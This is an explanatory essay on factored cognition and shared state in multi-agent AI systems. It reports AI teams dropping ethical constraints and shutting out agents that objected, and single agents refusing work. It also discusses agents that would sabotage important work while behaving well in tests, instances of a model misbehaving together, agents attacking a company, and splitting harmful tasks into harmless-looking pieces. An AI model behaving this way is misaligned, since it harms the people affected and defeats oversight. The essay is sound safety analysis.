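# Shared Files, Memory and Side Effects in Systems That Divide Reasoning Among AI Agents

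## What does each node see in a message-only decomposition tree?

HCH (a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH") is a thought experiment about a person who answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way, without end. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, defined it through an imaginary human, Hugh, and a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he could consult the machine. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), proposed HCH as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. Nobody can build HCH as defined, so he also described versions that could be built. In one of them, a prediction algorithm replaces the perfect imitation, and each copy of Hugh becomes the algorithm's guess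 at what a human would say after consulting more such guesses.

The process forms a tree. Each copy of Hugh is a node, a bounded thinker that receives a question from its parent (the node above), may send smaller questions to its children (the nodes below), and returns an answer. A tree is message-only if only these questions and answers pass between nodes.

Christiano did not know how capable a buildable version would be, and the definition alone is not enough to tell. The non-profit Ought took up the question in a research programme called factored cognition. The project's main page, *Factored Cognition*, describes its aim as finding out whether people can solve hard problems by combining small, mostly context-free contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". Ought asks the reader to imagine working on a question for 15 minutes with up to 100 assistants, who are fast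 copies of the reader and also have 15 minutes each. If each assistant has 100 assistants with the same time limit, the tree contains 10,101 thinkers and about 2,500 hours of thought.

### A multiplication in three workspaces

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the question "What is 351 * 5019?" as an example. Each node has a workspace containing its question, a body with the sub-questions it has asked and their answers, and its reply.

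The top node begins with the question and an empty body. It asks "What is 300 × 5019?", and a new workspace opens for a second node, which sees only that question. When the second node replies, 1,505,700 appears in the top node's body beside the sub-question. The top node then asks for 51 × 5019, gets 255,969 from a third node, adds the two numbers and replies with 1,761,669. The children may split their own questions further, and the table shows one way they could do so.

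| Node | Question | Sub-questions and answers | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top node | 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019? 1,505,700; 51 × 5019? 255,969 | 1,761,669 |
| First child | 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019? 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
| Second child | 51 × 5019? | 50 × 5019? 250,950 | 255,969 |

Each row shows everything that one node sees. The first child sees neither the number 351 nor any sign that something will be added to its answer. Nothing in the second child's input indicates that it has a sibling. The top node never sees the 15,057 that the first child used along the way. It receives only the answer, and must accept it or ask again.

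A real tree also needs a limit on its size, since otherwise a node could delegate forever. Ought attaches a budget of calls to each workspace, and without that limit the scheme becomes HCH. A node that asks a sub-question decides how much of its own budget the child may use, and the child reports back how much it used, so budget information passes between nodes along with the question and the answer.

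Each node is a workspace, and the person working in it can change. Ought noticed that if a human worker at the top node has 15 minutes and must wait for answers from its children, the wait either uses up the time or gives the worker extra time to think. Its preferred fix is to hand the workspace to a new worker after each sub-question. One person asks for 300 × 5019 and leaves. Another finds the answer, 1,505,700, in the workspace and asks for 51 × 5019, and a third adds the two results. Anything the first worker thought but did not write down is lost. In a talk about the project, Ought (2018) therefore gave each workspace a private scratchpad for intermediate notes. In the setup it describes, a different user answers each sub-question and has only a short time to do so, which is meant to stop people from remembering unwritten information and carrying it from one workspace to another.

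### The property stated exactly

Write *q* for a question and *H* for the policy of a node, that is, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what is in its workspace. At the start the workspace holds only *q*, and *H* either replies or asks a first sub-question *q*₁. The answer *a*₁ comes back and joins the workspace, *H* acts again on the enlarged workspace, and so on until it replies. For a node that asks *k* sub-questions,

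answer(*q*) = *H*(*q*; *q*₁, *a*₁; … ; *qₖ*, *aₖ*), where each *aᵢ* = answer(*qᵢ*).

The sub-questions bring in nothing new, because *H* chose the first with only *q* in view and each later one with only *q* and the earlier answers in view. (Private notes drop out for the same reason.) The formula therefore shortens to

answer(*q*) = *F*(*q*, *a*₁, … , *aₖ*).

A node's output is a function of its question and its children's answers. In the example, *F* takes "351 × 5019", 1,505,700 and 255,969 and yields 1,761,669. The talk describes the same idea in programmers' terms, calling the human policy a "stateless map" from contexts to actions, where a context is one fixed version of a workspace. A transition function then takes a context and an action and produces the new contexts. Asking a sub-question produces two contexts, the parent's workspace with the sub-question added and a fresh workspace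 for the child. Bottman and Richardson, in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, give a more abstract version using operads, mathematical structures for operations that have many inputs and one output. In their account, a question template is such an operation, and composing two operations means substituting a sub-answer into the template.

Information therefore passes between nodes only along the edges of the tree. Suppose the first child finds that 5019 is 3 × 1673, which might help its sibling. The sibling receives this fact only if the first child includes it in its reply and the top node copies it into the second question.

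It also follows that a question's place in the tree doesn't affect its answer. If *H* is deterministic, "What is 50 × 5019?" gets the same answer in two distant branches. With people or language models, whose answers vary, the two answers are separate draws from the same distribution. Ought uses this to avoid repeating work. Before showing a context to a worker, the system checks whether a worker has already acted on an identical one, and if so it reuses the recorded action.

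Nodes can still have background knowledge. Hugh knows English and his times tables in every workspace, just as a language model keeps what it learned in training. This knowledge belongs to *H*. Because it is the same for every node and does not change while the tree runs, nodes cannot use it to send each other information.

Ought's experiments with people did not always follow the formula. An end-of-year progress update (Ought, 2018) described participants called oracles, who had unlimited budgets and full background information. They directly answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about decomposition and left the more informative ones to other participants. An oracle can tailor an answer to background missing from the question, so the formula fails at those nodes. Relay, another of Ought's tools, did not enforce a tree. Participants took turns changing a workspace for up to about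 10 minutes each, starting from what the previous participant had left.

Language models made strict separation easier, because a fresh run of a model has no information from other runs unless somebody supplies it. The research group EleutherAI tried decomposition with GPT-3, an early large language model, on arithmetic tasks that the model could not otherwise solve, and offered the results as preliminary evidence for factored cognition. Arithmetic is easy to decompose because the rules of multiplication already determine the split. The Ought talk gives a much harder example, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, where a reader would normally have built up concepts over many earlier exercises and no node has time to do so. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes two ways of giving sub-questions to a model. In chain-of-thought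 decomposition, the model writes the sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text, so everything earlier in the text can influence each answer. Only factored decomposition has the message-only property, because the model answers each sub-question in a separate context and a later step recombines the answers.

### From workspaces to AI agents

Most present systems that divide work among models use agents. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program, the harness, runs in a loop. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window. When it needs something done it writes a tool call, a request to read a file, search the web or run a command, for example. The harness carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the transcript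 as the complete record of such a run, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's Research system uses this pattern, with a lead agent that coordinates the process and delegates to specialised subagents that run in parallel. The pattern closely matches the workspace model. The subagent's context window corresponds to the workspace, the orchestrator's instructions to the question, and the subagent's final message to the reply.

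One of Anthropic's products matches the message-only tree almost exactly, at least on paper. In a March 2026 version of its developer guide, Anthropic described the prompt that the parent writes as the "only channel from parent to subagent". Each subagent started a fresh conversation, kept its tool calls and their results there, and returned only its last message. A subagent could go through dozens of files and the parent would receive a short summary. Subagents could not create their own subagents in that version, so the tree had a single level. By default, Anthropic now lets subagents in Claude Code, its coding tool, delegate further, up to three layers below the main conversation.

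According to the same documentation, most subagents also start with the project's standing instruction files in their context window. These are harmless to the formula if nobody edits them during the task, for the same reason that Hugh's times tables are. Most also receive a snapshot of the state of the project's files, which the harness takes when the subagent starts. If a sibling changed a file a minute earlier, the snapshot may include that change even though the parent passed on nothing about it.

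Some departures from the simple tree mostly preserve the message-only property. Claude Code can start a fork, a subagent that inherits its parent's entire conversation. This amounts to a very long question, but it still passes down an edge from parent to child. A parent can also send a follow-up to a finished subagent, which then continues with its full history. The property still holds if the whole exchange counts as the question. Anthropic also describes agent teams, whose members work in separate context windows and send messages directly to each other. The diagram is then no longer a tree, but information still moves between agents in messages.

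### The four channels

Shared state is different. The term covers anything that one node can change and another can later read without a message between them. Once nodes have it, the formula needs a further input:

answer(*q*) = *F*(*q*, *a*₁, … , *aₖ*, *s*),

where *s* is whatever the node reads from the shared state while it works. Other nodes may have written *s*, and its content depends on when they did so. The same question can then get one answer at noon and another at five past, and a fact can get from one branch to another without appearing in any question or reply. There are four common channels of this kind.

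- A shared filesystem. In Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a guide to one of its hosted services, agents have separate conversation histories but work in the same filesystem, so the agent computing 300 × 5019 could save its working to a file and the agent computing 51 × 5019 could open it.
- A scratchpad that several nodes can read. One agent writes "5019 = 3 × 1673" on a page of notes for the whole team, and another finds the line there and uses it.
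- Persistent memory, meaning stored text or data that outlives the run that wrote it. A code-reviewing subagent in Claude Code can record a recurring bug in its memory directory on Monday, and on Thursday a new run of that subagent starts with the note already in its context window.
- External side effects, which are changes to the world outside the team of agents. One agent books the last seat on a flight, and a second agent that queries the airline's database finds the flight full.

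The channels overlap in practice, because a scratchpad or an agent's memory is often just a file, so they are named for how they are used. Files on a shared filesystem are usually the work itself, such as code or data, and an agent may pick up information from them that nobody meant to send. A scratchpad holds notes that agents write for one another during a task, while persistent memory holds information for later runs. A side effect can inform an agent without a written note, as when the agent that finds the flight full learns something about what happened elsewhere.

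## What was keeping nodes isolated meant to make safe?

The safety case for isolated nodes is spread across Christiano's and Ought's writings, and readers have to infer part of it from how a message-only tree behaves. It consists of five claims.

1. Local job: each node has one clear task, which is to help the node that asked.
2. Replay: a reviewer can run a node again on its recorded input, reuse its old answers, and check a tree by checking a sample of its nodes.
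3. Composition: if every node behaves well, and the step that combines their answers preserves good behaviour, the whole tree behaves well.
4. Small inputs: a node that reads little leaves an attacker little room for text that would corrupt it.
5. No planner: no node knows enough about the whole task to plan across it.

Ought explicitly makes the local-job claim. It also describes reusing answers and evaluating some of them in depth, but as ways to save labour and reward workers, so their use as safety measures is an inference. Christiano makes the claims about composition and small inputs, but as hopes rather than results. The no-planner claim is entirely an inference. It follows from the formula for a message-only node, and Ought treats the same fact as a danger.

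### A clear job and a repeatable record

In its taxonomy, Ought describes a node's job as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." This job description explains why Ought wanted data that no node can change in place. If a node could alter something that a distant node later reads, it would have to consider the effects on nodes it does not know about, as well as helping its parent. The parent's question gives no guidance about those nodes. In a message-only tree, the node computing 300 × 5019 affects other nodes only through its reply, so it only has to give a good reply.

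A child node's job can be clear and still be harmful. If the parent requests something it should not have, the most helpful child will supply it. The local-job claim makes it easy to judge whether a child did what its parent needed, but it does not settle whether the parent should have made the request.

Replay also relies on isolation, because a reviewer who has a node's workspace has everything needed to run the node again. If the node is a person or a language model, its answers vary, so the reviewer has to compare several and judge whether the recorded one was a likely result. Ought proposed reusing recorded answers, and this saves more work if the input contains pointers, references that a node can pass on without seeing what they refer to. For example, if a node decides how to measure the length of a list without looking at the items, that decision can be reused for any list.

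To check work, Ought suggested occasionally picking out a contribution and using the tree itself to decide its reward. A predictor that took less work to run could then learn to guess the results of these deep evaluations. If one node in a hundred gives a bad answer, a reviewer who checks 300 nodes at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 10,101 nodes in Ought's earlier thought experiment is bad, the chance of finding it with 300 checks is about 3 per cent. Replaying a node also won't reveal a mistake that it repeats, unless the reviewer has some independent way to recognise a good answer.

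### Christiano's argument for security amplification

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines many copies of himself working together. He calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with the person it is talking to, for instance by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. A copy might stop being corrigible by chance, say on one day in a million. A large group of mostly reliable copies is very unlikely to have more than one member failing this way at a time, so Christiano thinks a group can probably be made more reliable than its members.

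Adding more copies of an agent doesn't protect against what he calls an attack, a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, because ten copies that read the same corrupting argument will all fail. Security amplification is the problem of combining corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Isolation is meant to achieve this.

1. Assign every query a complexity *k*.
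2. Suppose that a group can answer any query by splitting it into less complex ones, until it reaches foundational queries, of complexity *k*₀, that are too simple to split.
3. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on an individual, and suppose that *k*ᴬ is greater than *k*₀. Every foundational query is then safe.
4. When a query of complexity *k*ᴬ or more arrives, the group splits it into pieces below *k*ᴬ, so no individual has to face a piece complex enough to be an attack.
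5. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. If a larger group is built from groups like this one, the threshold rises again, and the hope is that after enough rounds no feasible attack remains.

Much of this is supposition, and Christiano lists what someone would have to supply: a way of splitting queries, a suitable measure of complexity, and arguments that the pieces are simpler, that foundational queries are safe, and that corrigible individuals make a corrigible group. If that last claim, the composition claim, is false, a tree of well-behaved nodes could still behave badly as a whole, even if each node sees only a small input.

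Christiano proposed splitting queries through meta-execution, in which nodes work on a question through pointers and none of them needs to consider anything as complex as the whole. His example is an agent that malfunctions whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one node might handle "the sentence with this list of words" without opening the list, while other nodes each look at a single word. Together, the nodes could work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. Christiano later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

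The example also shows that "small" does not simply mean short, since three words are enough to cause the failure. Christiano defines complexity through an imaginary process that produces queries at random. The process chooses among strategies that a person without bad intentions might use, such as writing a random string or asking about an event in his own life. Half the time it follows one particular strategy, which is to generate a random query and then pick one of the sub-queries that come up in answering it. If *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that this process produces the query *Q*, then

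*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*).

Complexity is low for ordinary questions and high for strange ones. With base-2 logarithms, a query of complexity 20 appears about once in a million draws.

The definition gives a test for whether a sub-query *Q*′ is simpler than the query *Q* it came from. Suppose that answering any query involves *N* sub-queries, and let *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on be all the queries that could have led to *Q*′. The process uses the sub-query strategy half the time and then picks one of *N*, so each possible parent *Qᵢ* contributes *µ*(*Qᵢ*)/2*N* to the probability of *Q*′. Other strategies can also produce *Q*′, and so

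*µ*(*Q*′) > Σ *µ*(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*.

The sub-query is simpler than its parent if *µ*(*Q*′) is greater than *µ*(*Q*). The inequality guarantees this as long as *Q* accounts for at most 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of all the possible parents, so someone who sees only the sub-query must have little chance of guessing its parent. With *N* = 16 sub-queries, the limit is 1 in 32, so each sub-query must omit about five bits of information about its parent. In the multiplication example, each node asks two sub-questions, so the limit is 1 in 4. "What is 300 × 5019?" easily meets this limit because it could have come from 351 × 5019, 352 × 5019 or 399 × 5019.

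The argument relies on isolation to keep each child's input simpler than its parent's. The child's input leaves out most of the parent's, and a child that could also read the parent's question would have to handle input as complex as the parent's. However, the derivation covers only the questions that parents pass to their children. A node also reads its children's replies, which could contain an attack.

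Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one and expected to find a better one. He was more confident that simple queries are safe, at least for a thoughtful researcher who knows about every problem that others can think of. One person writing a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so testing whether 100 million random queries contain an attack seemed easy. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attacks and fairly unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰, but did not know where in between attacks would begin. The uncertain range runs from about 27 to about 100 bits.

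These are guesses about a careful human. A language model may go wrong on queries that a researcher would handle correctly, so a tree of model runs needs its own estimate of *k*ᴬ. If that estimate is below *k*₀, the argument fails at its third step.

### What small inputs cost

Foundational queries must be simple enough to be safe, but rich enough that a group can build every harder answer from them. Some human abilities can't be divided this way without loss. A person who has learned French from many examples may be able to translate a sentence only by reading all of it, without being able to observe how they do it. Christiano proposed dividing such tasks anyway and accepting the loss. If no node may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may be unable to translate French at all and able only to recommend a dictionary.

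He describes the result as replacing the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, ten times the number he felt fairly safe about. The question of universality, as he calls it, is whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable. If they could, enough lookups in a giant table of human responses to simple queries could in principle produce behaviour of any sophistication. If not, the designers would have to let nodes read more, raising *k*₀ towards *k*ᴬ.

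Christiano suggested that the system could get missing knowledge from outside the tree by learning a good policy for using information in its environment, including human expertise. He also noted that outside facts carry risks as well as benefits, so the problem of what a node can safely read would arise again with this information.

### An early experiment with separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to an early test of these ideas with a language model. It tests whether answering sub-questions in separate contexts makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The study uses 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four existing test sets, and a single model with the same base as Claude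 1.3.

One sample question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" in a fresh context containing only that question, and gives 1996. In another fresh context, it gives 2004 for Paramore. The model then sees the original question together with both answers and chooses "yes". In the other two methods, ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and chain-of-thought decomposition, the model does everything in one context.

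The researchers tested faithfulness by cutting the model's reasoning short, or by planting a mistake in it and having the model continue from there. If the final answer changed, the model was probably relying on the reasoning. They also added misleading cues to the prompt, either a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". A model that follows such a cue without mentioning it has given an unfaithful account of how it reached its answer.

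| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Final answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

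The test with the wrong suggestion is the most relevant to small inputs. The suggestion did much less damage when the model answered sub-questions in contexts that did not contain it. Some damage remained, probably because the suggestion was still in the contexts where the model wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers. A mild hint is also very different from an attack. The "A" cue had little effect on any of the three methods, and the researchers thought the small gain for factored decomposition was noise.

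Separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought, but accuracy was still 2.1 points higher than when the same model saw worked examples and answered without reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them instead of rewording them. The planted mistakes matter to the safety case in two ways. A final answer that depends on its parts is easier to explain from the record, but it also inherits their errors.

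The result is now dated. It covers one early model and four sets of short questions, and the researchers could not check their measures against the model's true reasoning.

### Good nodes can make a bad tree

The composition claim is easy to prove for arithmetic. If 1,505,700 and 255,969 are correct, and the top node has split the problem correctly and adds them without error, then 1,761,669 is also correct. The same reasoning applies at every level, so correctness passes from the bottom of the tree to the top. This proof works because addition preserves correctness. A proof for corrigibility would need a similar fact, and Christiano warned that a group of corrigible individuals need not be corrigible.

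Christiano gives the case of a node that asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look sensible, and each child node may answer honestly. But the description will leave things out, and the second child looks for the behaviour that scores best on the description as written. The group can end up pursuing a faulty version of the user's values, though every node was trying to help. Christiano thinks that to prevent this, the person at each node would need not only to be sensible but also to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid setting them up. He also feared that a large group might favour ideas and habits that spread easily through it, whatever their effects, but thought that applying the same security and reliability methods to groups could probably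 solve this.

A later proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, cited in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), supports this worry by showing that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. Anderson concludes more generally that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has.

Even ordinary mistakes become harder to avoid as a tree grows because, as Ought pointed out, the chance of at least one failed call rises with the number of calls. If each of 10,101 nodes fails independently once in 10,000 times, the chance that at least one fails is about 64 per cent. A mistake by the top node goes straight into the final answer. Whether a lower node's mistake gets there depends on how carefully the parent nodes treat what they receive, and on whether their children tell them how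 far to trust it.

### When a team drops what a single agent keeps

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The team members had different roles, communicated with each other and worked towards a common goal. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, built 12 tasks in which the business goal conflicts with ethical conduct.

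In ten of the tasks, the managers, specialists and interns of a simulated consultancy emailed each other and produced a proposal for a client. Each task was modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. The other two tasks went to a team of programmers. One was to build a news recommender that maximised views, using data in which false stories attracted more views than true ones. The other was to write a policy on treating possible sepsis patients, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. To keep the comparison fair, the single agent in the consultancy tasks also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

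For the consultancy, a language model scored each proposal for business value and for ethics. The ethics scale came from Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains its models to follow, so a lower ethics score means a proposal was further from the developer's own standard. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher than single agents for business value but 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the work more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters, who were crowdworkers rather than experts in ethics and did not know which system had written a proposal, also favoured the single agents, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

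In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shen and colleagues describe one case in which a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income postal areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

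Transcripts suggested that this happened because agents with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, did their part without considering the ethical concerns that agents with a broad role raised. The other agents ignored emails from the worried agents and then stopped including them. Shen and colleagues found that a team tended to drop any constraint the manager had not written into the sub-task, and in these tasks the missing constraint was ethics. A single agent working alone, by contrast, saw the whole problem throughout.

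The consultancy matters most here because its agents communicated by email, while the programmers worked on a shared codebase. Its agents could write to colleagues as well as to a manager and kept a history of earlier messages, so it was not a message-only tree. Still, its main failure can occur whenever an agent receives a narrow assignment, as every node below the top of a tree does. Leaving out context protected the model from a misleading hint in the 2023 experiment, but in the consultancy's assignments it removed a reason for restraint. The five bits that a sub-query discards may contain either a misleading hint or a reason for restraint.

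The gap varies by model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost disappeared in the sepsis task. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed as wide. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models, one of which scored low for ethics even as a single agent. Better training of individual agents can evidently narrow the gap, but it did not do so on every task, so finding out whether it has worked requires testing the team.

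### No node can plan, and no node can notice

The argument for the no-planner claim starts with the limited information each node has. If a model would sabotage important work but behave well in tests, a run of it that sees only "What is 50 × 5019?" cannot tell whether the calculation is important or a test. To divide a plan among themselves, several runs would have to put it into their questions and replies, where other nodes and human reviewers could find it.

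This protection is weaker near the top of the tree, because the top node sees the whole question and a large sub-question can reveal a lot about its purpose. Isolation also doesn't make runs of the same model independent, since they can act alike without agreeing on a plan. Anderson, drawing on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, argues that when a situation leads one instance of a model to misbehave, other instances are likely to misbehave too. He therefore recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from another family.

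Keeping a node ignorant of the larger task stops it from planning, but also from noticing problems. Ought warned that a large tree may break down even when every node does its best and makes no mistake it could recognize, because "no one can see the big picture". The proposed remedy, reflection, lets nodes inspect the tree, but this gives up some of the ignorance that kept them from planning. Someone with bad intentions can also exploit that ignorance by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

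The no-planner and composition claims are therefore in tension. A parent node has to give its children any constraint they must follow, and each piece of information it gives them reveals more of the whole task.

| Claim | Origin | What it requires of inputs | What it requires of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local job | Ought states it | The question makes clear what the parent needs | The reply is the node's only effect on other nodes |
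| Replay | Ought describes caching and occasional deep evaluation; the safety use is a reconstruction | The record contains everything the node read | The reply depends only on the recorded input, and a reviewer can judge its quality |
| Composition | Christiano lists it as something to prove | The question includes every constraint that the child must respect | Replies report doubts, and combining good replies gives a good result |
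| Small inputs | Christiano states it as a hope | Questions and children's replies are less complex than the simplest attack | Sub-questions leave out enough about the parent, and replies carry no attack upwards |
| No planner | Reconstruction | Nothing reveals the whole task or other nodes' work | Questions and replies carry no hidden plan |

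## How much shared state did the original theory allow?

Ought treated the message-only tree as a starting point. In its taxonomy, published in March 2018, Ought called the simplest designs insufficient for non-trivial problems and then extended them one step at a time. By July, it had also released two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, according to that month's *Progress update* (2018).

The extensions let a node learn many things that no message states explicitly, mostly by letting it read more. Three also let a node change something that another node or worker may later read, and Ought limited where such a change could go.

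### Notes and pointers

The simplest extension is a note for a successor. Ought takes a worker *H*, who has 15 minutes for a task *x*, and lets *H* work several times in a row. With three turns the process is

*f*(*x*, 3) = *H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The innermost call runs first, and the number in each call is how many turns remain. The last worker receives the task, a zero and the second worker's notes. It can learn from the notes, for example, that an approach failed, even if the person who set the task never mentioned it. But the notes are one of the worker's inputs, so a reviewer who has kept them can still rerun the turn.

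Notes and messages both fail when the data are too big to pass on, such as a list of a million items to sort. Pointers solve this by letting a node refer to data without reading them. If a parent writes "What is [300] × [5019]?", the bracketed numbers become pointers and its child receives the question "What is #1 × #2?" The child can open #2 and see 5019, or pass it unopened to another node. To summarise a book, a node opens a pointer that leads to the first sentence and a second pointer, then opens the second pointer, and continues as far as it needs to.

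A child can now learn something its parent does not know. The parent may forward a pointer to a book it never opened, and the child may find a fact there that no other node has read. The formula for a message-only node still holds as long as the question *q* includes everything its pointers lead to and none of that ever changes. But a short question can now give a node a large input, so a designer who relies on small inputs for security has to limit how much a node may open as well as how long its question is. Ought wanted the visible part of every workspace to have a fixed maximum size.

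Pointers also make recorded work easier to reuse. The December edition of Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes a test of this on Affable, a later prototype. Affable's developer, Derek Elkins, used question-answering to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express any computation. After people had worked through two short expressions, the program could evaluate every later expression from their recorded actions, including expressions that loop forever. The people had acted on the form of each expression and left most of its content hidden behind pointers, so their actions applied to expressions they had never seen.

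### Consulting the same node again

In a plain tree, a child's work ends when it replies. Ought also considered letting the parent keep a pointer to the child and ask it more questions. The idea comes from Christiano's strong HCH, in which messages can contain pointers to data and to other nodes. Weak HCH allows only plain text messages.

Suppose a parent creates a node and receives a pointer to it, @1. It asks @1 for the size of a football field and gets an answer along with a new pointer, @2, to the node as it is after that exchange. The parent can now ask @2 "What about a soccer field?" because @2 has the earlier question in its workspace. @1 still points to the original node, which has no record of any question. The parent can return to either version as often as it likes.

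A parent can also pass these pointers to other nodes. A node that receives @2 can ask about a conversation that the parent never described. In one of Ought's examples, a parent tells one node to let two others debate a question and to return a list of their arguments. All information still passes through messages, but the parent no longer writes or reads all of them.

A commenter on an AI alignment forum objected that this change might remove the need to decompose questions. The objection concerns iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training models on such trees. A human answers questions with help from the current model, the next model is trained to reproduce the answers they gave together, and the process repeats. Only the human explicitly divides the question.

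After a few rounds the model may be more capable than the human. If the human can consult the same copy repeatedly, the easiest course is to give it the whole question and keep asking it to continue. The next model then has no division of work to imitate. The result is a model that oversees its successor and has more time to think than the successor does. The commenter allowed that this might work, but it is no longer factored cognition. Designers could tell the human not to work this way, but the commenter suspected that they would then be choosing how much security to give up for capability.

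Ought's account of human workers gives part of an answer. Nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume from it twice, so a pointer such as @2 has to lead to a workspace, and a different person may handle each follow-up. If each worker can see only a small part of the workspace, a long conversation soon becomes too long for any of them to read, and they have to divide the work again. This answer gets weaker as the visible part gets larger, because a model whose context window can hold an entire project has little reason to divide it.

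### Two children and one register

Ought next considered letting workers overwrite their workspaces instead of only adding to them. In its example, workers must find how many dimes would fill a bathtub. Register A of the workspace holds the volume of a dime, and register B holds a list of five possible approaches. The next worker tries all five and stores the results in register A, which erases the volume. Later workers see only the latest revision. Ought noted that they may therefore act differently from a single person who had watched every change.

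Each register in this example belongs to a single workspace, so overwriting it does not affect other nodes directly. Now suppose two children of the same parent share a register that holds the number 100. The parent asks the first child to double the number in the register, store the result there and report it. It asks the second child to add 10 to the number in the register, store the result there and report it. Then the parent adds the two replies.

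| Order of work | Doubling child replies | Adding child replies | Parent's total | Register at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling child finishes first | 200 | 210 | 410 | 210 |
| Adding child finishes first | 220 | 110 | 330 | 220 |
| Both read before either writes | 200 | 110 | 310 | 110 or 200 |

In all three cases, both children follow their instructions and the parent adds correctly. The total still depends on timing, which none of the three workspaces records. A reviewer who reruns the doubling child with only its question cannot tell whether 200 or 220 was the right reply.

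This is why Ought wanted data that no node can change in place. When changes bypass the parent, a node's job becomes unclear. In the doubling example, it is unclear whether the child should wait for its sibling and whether it should restore the 100 when it has finished. Trying to help the parent does not settle either question, because the child does not know that it has a sibling.

Christiano made the same choice and gave a fuller reason. Programmers who change data in place rely on conventions about which part of a program may change what, and every program has its own. Nodes in a tree would have to know the right conventions from the start, whereas they already understand what it means to answer a question accurately and helpfully.

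If the example uses versioned copies, the parent gives both children a pointer to version 0 of the register, which will always contain 100. The doubling child creates version 1, containing 200, and the adding child creates version 2, containing 110. Each returns a pointer to its new version. The total is 310 whichever child works first, and rerunning either child gives the same result.

If the two operations are meant to run in sequence, the parent can wait for version 1 and pass it to the adding child, which then replies with 210. The parent's questions now show the order of work. However, versioning does not determine which copy should count as the current one. The parent has to choose between the copies or merge them, and to do that it needs information about what both children did.

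### Workspaces that stay open

A reply normally closes a workspace, so any mistakes in it can no longer be corrected. Ought also described a tree in which every workspace stays open after producing an answer. Each workspace can start with the answer "I don't know", which a series of workers then improves. When a worker changes an answer, the system copies the new answer into the parent's workspace and marks that workspace as stale, to show that someone should look at it again. If a worker rewords a sub-question, the system marks the child's workspace as stale too.

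Suppose the child working on 300 × 5019 in the earlier multiplication replies 1,505,070, with two digits swapped. The parent's total is then 1,761,039. A later worker corrects the child's answer to 1,505,700, the parent's workspace becomes stale, and someone changes the total to 1,761,669. Anyone who reads the total before that change gets the wrong number.

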